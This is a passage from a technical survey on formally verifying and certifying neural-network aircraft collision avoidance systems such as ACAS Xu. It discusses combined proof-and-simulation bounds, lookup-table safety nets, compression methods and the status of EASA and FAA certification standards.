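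Passing the test provides only statistical evidence. If 3,000 recorded seconds contain no mismatch, the rule for clean runs in the previous section puts the mismatch rate below about 0.1% of seconds, provided the seconds are independent and typical. At that rate, there could still be up to a 6% chance of at least one mismatch in a 60-second encounter. The proof doesn't cover these mismatches, though most of them might be harmless.

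Farrell and colleagues describe several case studies, three of which compare models with hardware. For a drone that sprays water on burning buildings, engineers generated tests from a digital model and compared the drone's behaviour with the model's predictions. In a project on robotic grasping of space debris, some requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed revealed the limits of the hardware. A third project combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments for a robot that hands table legs to a person, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others.

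### Proving part of the range and sampling the rest

A proof that covers only some encounters can still make simulation more informative. Let $A$ be the encounters that the proof covers and $B$ all the others. Then

$$P(\text{NMAC}) = P(A)\,P(\text{NMAC} \mid A) + P(B)\,P(\text{NMAC} \mid B)$$

Suppose the encounter model puts 90% of encounters in $A$, where the proof rules out an NMAC. The researchers then draw 1.5 million runs from $B$ alone and see no NMAC, which limits the probability there to about 2 in a million at 95% confidence. The overall limit is

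$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{2}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The same number of clean runs drawn from all encounters would give a weaker limit of 2 in a million. Sampling alone would take 15 million clean runs to match the combined result. If the proof covered 99% of encounters, the combined limit would fall to 2 in 100 million.

This calculation depends on the encounter model for both the 90% and the mix of encounters that the simulation draws from $B$. If 30% of real encounters fell outside the proof, the limit would rise to 6 in 10 million, even if the mix of encounters within $B$ were right. If the mix were wrong as well, the calculation would give no reliable limit.

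An encounter belongs in $A$ only if the whole flight meets the proof's assumptions. Most of the proofs described so far assume that the intruder flies straight. Under that assumption, an encounter that starts in the proved range belongs in $B$ if the intruder turns 20 seconds later. The 90% must exclude such encounters, so the share in $A$ could be much smaller than the share that starts in the proved range.

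The formula can use zero only if the proof covers the system that flies. Bak and Tran's proof for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s does not justify a zero for an aircraft using the original prototype networks. It could justify one for an aircraft that rounded its inputs in the same way as the system in the proof, if the plant model was right and the proof also covered the time between checks. If ownship speeds were spread evenly from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, the range in the proof would contain 18% of encounters, and the zero would only lower a limit of 2 in a million to about 1.6 in a million. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, so the real gain would be close to nothing.

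If the proof does not apply, the combined calculation gives no information about 90% of encounters, because nobody simulated them. A cautious team could simulate another 1.5 million flights in $A$. If those also had no failures, the overall limit would be 2 in a million without relying on the proof, though the confidence that both limits hold at once could be as low as 90%.

### Attaching probabilities to sets

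The mixed calculation needs the probability of a set of encounters, and some methods calculate such probabilities as part of the proof. The cell-by-cell calculation for VerticalCAS did this for the closed loop. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does it for a single network evaluation.

They assume that each input varies independently according to a normal distribution. (Inputs that vary together need a change of coordinates first.) A box with limits $a_i$ and $b_i$ then has probability

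$$P(\text{box}) = \prod_i \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right]$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of input $i$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With five inputs, a box that extends one standard deviation either side of the mean in each of them has a probability of about 15%.

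The program looks for boxes in which the network satisfies the property everywhere and boxes in which it violates the property everywhere. It takes the most probable undecided box and runs the network on random inputs from it, favouring samples whose outputs are close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the property. A regression tree fitted to these samples cuts the box into pieces, and CROWN, a linear-bound method, tries to prove that the property holds or fails throughout each piece. An unlucky sample can slow the program down by leading to poor cuts, but it cannot produce a false result because the guarantee comes from CROWN.

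Li and colleagues tested property 2 on nine of the prototype networks and compared their method with ProbStar, which attaches probabilities to star sets. The figures below are the published results converted to the percentage of inputs, weighted by probability, that violate the property.

| Previous advisory | $\tau$ | Hull method | ProbStar | Both limits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak left | 1 s | 0.8 to 7.6% | 2.0 to 10.7% | 2.0 to 7.6% |
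| weak right | 0 s | 2.8 to 7.7% | 3.1 to 8.6% | 3.1 to 7.7% |
| strong left | 60 s | 2.1 to 8.7% | 2.1 to 12.1% | 2.1 to 8.7% |
| strong right | 5 s | 0 to 2.7% | 0 to 4.6% | 0 to 2.7% |

The hull method gave the narrower range for all nine networks, but ProbStar proved a larger share of inputs to be violations in eight of them. The hull method took between 47 and 386 seconds per network, while a simpler method that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish any of them within two hours. If both tools used the same input distribution, their limits are all valid, and taking the tighter limit at each end gives the best estimate.

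A solver that returns only yes or no would report property 2 as violated for nearly all of these networks, whereas these ranges show how common the violations are. The ranges are still too wide for a safety case, and they depend on the chosen normal distribution, which may not match the inputs that occur in flight. The results also give no information about collisions.

(The paper describes property 2 as requiring that "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory. In the original property it must not be the worst, which makes more sense for a slow intruder far away. The low violation rates suggest that the tests used the original version.)

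### Controllers that see through cameras

The prototype networks take five numbers with known ranges as input, whereas a grey-scale image of 400 by 600 pixels has 240,000 inputs, and no formula describes which images a real runway could produce. A box of small pixel changes around one photograph contains mostly meaningless noise and excludes realistic variations such as the same runway at dusk.

One solution is to search over scenes rather than pixels, as the compositional falsification of Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia does in the emergency braking example described earlier. VerifAI, a toolkit from the same research group, applies this search to complete simulations. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues used it to test an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft along a runway centreline by camera. They varied conditions such as the time of day, the clouds and the starting position in the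 X-Plane flight simulator. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the centreline or left the runway, and retraining the network on the results removed several kinds of failure. Every failure it found occurred in simulation, but the search could not prove that none remained.

Replacing the camera with a generative model makes a proof possible. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a network to produce runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few extra numbers that account for other differences between images. They joined this network to the taxiing controller. The combined network has only a few inputs, so the closed-loop methods for small networks apply again. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for every image that the generator can produce. A real camera may produce images that the generator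 can't, so they also measured how well the generator covered real images. Geng, Waite and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such models are valid substitutes for the real environment (*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, 2025).

Their own method measures how far the vision system's estimates are from the truth and uses a limit on that error in an ordinary reachability analysis, without modeling the images. The limit comes from conformal prediction. For example, if 99 test runs each give one error, the limit can be set at the 95th smallest. The error from a new run under the same conditions is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it will be no larger than this limit with at least 95% probability.

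An error limit for a whole drive must hold at every step. Dividing the permitted 5% failure rate equally among 90 steps would leave less than 0.06% for each, which would make the limits very loose. Geng and colleagues noticed that the errors depend strongly on the vehicle's position, so they divided the positions into a few regions and gave each its own limit. Using seven regions allows each a failure rate of about 0.7%. A search algorithm places the borders so that the limits add as little as possible to the reachable sets.

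They tested the method on two systems and compared it with an earlier method whose limits depend on time instead of position. The figures below are for the new method's smallest reachable sets and for the time-based version with the best value in the second column.

| System and method | Main result | Test runs within the error limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, by position | total width of sets 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
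| Mountain car, by time | total width of sets 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Model racing car, by position | at least 20.95 cm from the wall | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Model racing car, by time | at least 19.99 cm from the wall | 94.7% | 198 hours |

The mountain car is the weak-engine exercise described earlier, now with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images. The racing car is a tenth of full size and uses a laser scanner. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the number of possible paths grows quickly, and the program has to merge similar ones. With at most 25 paths per step, the analysis took 49 hours but proved a distance of only 9 cm from the wall. With 100 paths, it took 109 hours and proved the full 20.95 cm.

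The racing car result covers five seconds of driving, and its 95% guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 5%, far above the 2 in 10 million of the mixed calculation. More data would allow a stronger guarantee, but conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 test runs to give any limit with a one-in-a-million failure rate. The guarantee also applies only to new runs under the same conditions as the test runs. The mountain car's limits allow for blur because the test images were blurred, but they might not hold in fog.

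### A proof about a model

The main objection is that a proof about a model is only as reliable as the model. Julian and Kochenderfer found that small changes in the assumed motion could bring an NMAC into the computed set. Simulation has the same weakness because it also needs a plant model. If the proof and the simulation in the mixed calculation use the same wrong model, their results can agree and both be wrong.

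A proof at least shows which assumptions to test. Flight testers can measure the accelerations pilots use in an ordinary descent and compare them with the range the VerticalCAS proof allows, 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s². If some pilots respond at 6 ft/s², the proof does not cover them, and the designers know what they have to change. Even a million simulations without an NMAC would not show how much weaker the response could get before NMACs began to appear, unless somebody thought to vary it.

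This helps only with the assumptions the researchers treated as uncertain. In the HorizontalCAS proof, they varied the turn rates but kept both speeds constant. A real aircraft may slow down in a steep turn, and the proof does not show how much slowing it could tolerate.

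## Lookup-table backups and the route to certification

The methods described so far are meant to show that a network's advice keeps the aircraft apart. A more modest aim is to make the network's advice match the lookup table's, and to store the table's answers in a "safety net" for states where the two might differ. Designers can build one without a plant model because they only compare the network with the table and don't have to predict how the aircraft will move.

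1. Before any flight, the designers divide the encounter states into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table.
2. For each box $b$, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners, $D_{\text{table}}(b)$. A network verifier determines which advisories the network could give anywhere inside, $D_{\text{net}}(b)$.
3. If the verifier cannot prove that $D_{\text{net}}(b) \subseteq D_{\text{table}}(b)$, the box goes into the safety net along with the table's entries for it.
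4. In flight, a check module looks for the current state in the safety net first. If the state lies in a stored box, the aircraft uses the table's entries. Otherwise it runs the network.

A spurious counterexample can make a closed-loop proof fail, but here it only adds a box to the safety net that takes a few bytes to store. The dangerous error is for a faulty verifier to approve a box that belongs there.

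### 304,000 boxes

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) built a safety net for the horizontal ACAS Xu tables. They considered only aircraft at the same altitude ($\tau = 0$), with the ownship at 438 ft/s and the intruder at 414 ft/s. The remaining variables were distance and two angles, and they divided the space of these variables into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes.

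DeepPoly, a fast verifier that computes over-approximations, checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another exact solver, Planet, then took between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. Most of these boxes were in regions where the system orders a turn, because the scores of competing advisories are close there.

Christensen and colleagues report that the researchers trained networks of two shapes, which agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of states. These percentages are a poor guide to how the networks perform in dangerous encounters. At distances beyond 10,000 ft, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that answer would match the table 95% of the time there. Below 5,000 ft the share is 15%, and the networks' agreement with the table fell as the distance got shorter.

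Published figures for the networks' memory differ widely. Damour and colleagues put the 45 prototype networks at 150 MB, while Katz and colleagues put them at under 3 MB. Christensen and colleagues give 122 MB and 218 MB for the two new sets. The layer sizes support the smallest figure. Each prototype network has 13,305 adjustable numbers, which take up 53 kB at four bytes each, so 45 networks need 2.4 MB. It would take about 2,300 such networks to fill 122 MB. The 122 MB figure may be the result of a misplaced decimal point, since the 2021 paper describes 23 tables, and one network for each would take up 1.22 MB.

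The choice of speeds is a more serious limitation. Damour and colleagues argue that the speeds they chose are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft receive similar advisories. But most of the collisions Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship and a much faster intruder.

Letting both speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023), a set of slides by a member of the same team, gives later results for both cases. The row labels appear to refer to different ways of training the networks.

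| Networks | Proved at fixed speeds | Time | Proved with both speeds free | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype networks | 84% | 5 days | not reported | over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | not reported | over a month |
| "deel-lip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

Even the best result with free speeds leaves 2.4 million boxes for the safety net. Recording the limits of a five-dimensional box takes 40 bytes, so these boxes would need about 97 MB before any table entries were added. That is most of the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues thought existing avionics could hold, and the boxes cover only $\tau = 0$.

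In about 13% of the boxes, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the comparison accepts any of them from the network. If the table gives "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, a network that alternated between the two inside that box would pass. The hybrid system can therefore behave differently from the table even if every proof is correct.

### Safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS

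Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, ran their networks at every grid point of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS instead of using a verifier, and stored each point where the advisory was wrong. They trained the networks only to pick the best advisory, not to reproduce the table's scores, and kept the best of five training runs for each network.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
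|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the safety net | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

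Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB needed for the ACAS Xu table, and describe reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS. But ACAS Xu is a different and much larger system. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, which at one byte per point would take 2.05 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS. In both cases the networks and safety net together are larger than the list, so although the study shows that the construction works, it doesn't yet show that it saves memory. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list. For VerticalCAS, the excess comes from the way the program stores exceptions, at about 280 bytes each, and the researchers estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

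The guarantee applies only at the grid points, and in flight the system rounds any state between them to the nearest grid point. The HorizontalCAS grid has a point every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 785 ft at a distance of 10,000 ft. The original tables avoid such coarse rounding by interpolating scores between grid points. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* cites simulations in which nearest-point lookup was accurate enough for ACAS, but those simulations tested only a sample of cases and are not part of the guarantee.

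Rounding helps with closed-loop verification because it makes the controller give one advisory per grid cell, as Bak and Tran's backward search requires. The same search could therefore in principle be run on a network and its safety net together.

The grid check also has to use the code that will run on the aircraft. Pagetti describes a tool that converts networks into C code whose outputs differ from the originals by about one part in a million. This difference matters only when two advisories have nearly equal scores. It could then change the advisory at a point that the designers had checked and left out of the safety net. Repeating the check with the final code on the final processor would catch such changes.

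It is unclear how well the method would scale to the standardised system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid over the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. If 40 networks were again wrong at 0.35% of points, the safety net would contain 168 million entries. At 21 bytes each, enough for five coordinates and an advisory, it would take up 3.5 GB, not much less than the 4 GiB table the networks were meant to replace. The real error rate might be quite different, but it would have to be below 0.35% for the method to save much storage.

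### Agreement on advisories without agreement on scores

A network that matches the table's best advisory in every state can still lead to a different decision in flight, because the real system averages scores over several possible states. Suppose states A and B are equally likely given the sensor readings. The table scores left 10 points better than right in A and 2 points worse in B, so left is better by 4 points on average. A network might score left 2 points better than right in A and 10 points worse in B. Its best advisory is the same as the table's in each state, but on average it scores right 4 points better.

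The same problem arises with several intruders, since ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder to choose one advisory. A safety net that compares only the best advisory covers neither case. Extending the guarantee to both would require proving a limit on the error in every score, which is much harder than proving that the best advisories match.

### As safe as the table

If all these problems were solved, the hybrid would be exactly as safe as the table. The evidence for the table's safety is mostly statistical and comes from the simulations, tuning and flight tests described earlier. Jeannin and colleagues' formal comparison found advisories that conflicted with their safety theorem.

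The simulations are good evidence that the system prevents many more collisions than it causes, but they don't rule out a flight like Bak and Tran's tail chase. If the table also turns the ownship into the intruder's path, the safety net will preserve that turn. It would even override a network that performed better than the table, as the single large network may have in the 2016 simulations.

The tables don't always behave as engineers expect, either. Some of the ten standard properties fail in the newer tables, so Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the property should count as the correct behaviour. A safety net that falls back on the table assumes, without checking, that the table is correct.

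Investigating this further doesn't require a neural network, because the closed-loop methods can also analyse a table. Irfan and colleagues did this for an early version of the small-drone system at one pair of speeds. A similar analysis of the standardised table would strengthen the safety case more than a slightly closer match between the network and the table.

### The certification argument

Aviation authorities certify airborne software by checking that its developers followed an accepted process, set out in the standard DO-178C. In this process, engineers write requirements, trace each one to lines of code, and test the code until the tests have exercised all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this fits neural networks badly, because nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight and a single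 test can exercise all of a network's code.

An assurance case offers another way to organise the evidence. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence and a stated line of reasoning. It can also include "defeaters", which are circumstances in which a claim would fail. Damour and colleagues wrote one with 120 elements for their hybrid controller. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, developed the approach into reusable patterns based on the draft of a new industry standard. In outline, the argument for the hybrid runs as follows:

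- The lookup table is the requirement, because the aviation authorities have recognised the standard that contains it.
- The designers have found every region where the network might depart from the table. The evidence is the box-by-box verification.
- The aircraft never relies on the network in those regions. The evidence is the safety net and the check module, which engineers can develop as conventional software.
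- The complete system behaves like the table in operation. The evidence is a set of simulations that compare the two in many encounters.

Damour and colleagues included the simulations because of a defeater (a reason to doubt a claim). Matching a standardised table may not be enough, since a network is opaque and its properties may therefore be incomplete in ways nobody has noticed.

Treating the table as the requirement makes the argument unusually strong for a neural network. Most networks have no complete specification. For example, nobody could write down the right answer for every photograph of a runway. Here the table supplies the answers, so a finite check can replace an estimate of how well the network generalises. But all four claims depend on the table, including the last, because the simulations test whether the hybrid matches it. The argument therefore can't reveal a fault that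 the table and the hybrid share.

Gabreau and colleagues call their work a free interpretation of an unfinished standard and warn that parts of it may have to change. It is a proposal to regulators, none of whom has accepted it.

### What the ACAS Xu standard specifies

RTCA and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for avionics in the United States and Europe, issued the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275. The standard sets minimum performance requirements for the whole system, including how it tracks other aircraft.

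Christensen and colleagues compare the standard with HorizontalCAS. The standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots (1,013 ft/s) for both aircraft, whereas HorizontalCAS uses one fixed speed for each. It requires the system to track head-on intruders out to 14 nautical miles, or about 85,000 ft. Its turn advisories give a direction and a target track angle, while the prototype networks choose between weak and strong turns. The standardised system can also combine turns with climbs and descents, reverse an advisory, and coordinate with the other aircraft.

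The decision logic in the standard uses lookup tables. Neural networks were still only being explored as a replacement when Irfan and colleagues wrote in 2020, and both 2026 studies also describe them as still being explored. There appears to be no public record of a fielded ACAS X system that uses a neural network.

### Regulators in late 2026

Aviation standards grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures down to level D for minor ones and level E for those with no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, which suggests level A or B. No regulator has yet set out a general route to certifying neural networks at those levels.

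The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its expectations in a concept paper, Issue 02 of which dates from 2024. EASA asks for "learning assurance", or evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. Applicants must test the network on independent data, show that it is stable across its whole operating range, and give numerical limits on how much worse it may do on new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B.

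Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets several of these objectives automatically, because the designers have checked every possible input to the rounded system. They train and test on the same data, normally a serious mistake, and justify this by saying there are no new inputs to generalise to. That is true on the grid, but between grid points the system has rounding error instead of generalisation error. They also did the mapping to EASA's objectives themselves, and don't report that EASA has endorsed it.

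In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which widens the scope from machine learning to artificial intelligence. It separates the limits on generalisation that developers predict from those they verify afterwards. This distinction suits safety nets, because theory predicts only loose limits but developers can check every point on a finite grid. Christensen and colleagues used Issue 02 as their reference because the consultation on Issue 03 was still open and its contents could change.

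SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing the industry standard that both regulators could adopt. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States (AS6983 in some earlier papers). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date passed, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as in development. EUROCAE's page for the working group lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

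Publication would not open a route to certification for ACAS Xu networks in any case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. A separate document on reinforcement learning, the method used to train the Boeing network that Cofer's group examined, has a target date of June 2027.

The FAA has no equivalent set of detailed requirements. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours starting with low-risk applications and with networks that stop learning before they enter service. It agrees on the evidence for each project through a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and pilots are free to ignore the recommendations.

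The FAA also worries that ED-324 focuses on the development process rather than the finished network. The FAA wants measurements of the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover its operating range. A safety net would do well on coverage, but it could be too sensitive, because a tiny input change that crosses a rounding boundary can change the advisory.

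DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows formal proofs to replace some tests in the certification of conventional software. For neural networks, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal analysis as one of several methods that EASA is exploring, and EASA has managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to identify concrete ways of showing compliance. Simulation is more firmly established than proof in collision avoidance, where large encounter studies and risk ratios are a standard part of the safety case. According to Christensen and colleagues, however, statistical testing alone is not sufficient for a neural network under EASA's guidance.

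### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues compress the table without a neural network, so there is no network to certify. They use a binary decision diagram, which finds the advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state and stores each repeated part only once.

For example, a diagram for the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)" can test y first and stop immediately if y is false. If y is true, it only has to test whether x or z is true. The order of the tests greatly affects the diagram's size. For one of the five ACAS Xu tables, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 tests to 483,638.

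Each table takes 944 MB, while each diagram takes between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and all five diagrams together take 11.9 MB. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the scores, but a plain list of advisories would still need about 90 MB per table. The researchers ran the generated code on every entry and confirmed that the diagrams give the table's advisory at every grid point. On four small embedded computers, a diagram took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, while the networks took 72 to 514.

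A diagram contains no learned weights, so its developers could seek certification under the existing software rules without waiting for ED-324. They would still have to deal with 1.5 million lines of generated code. The diagrams also share the main weakness of the German safety nets, which is that without scores they can handle only one intruder at a time. Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger.
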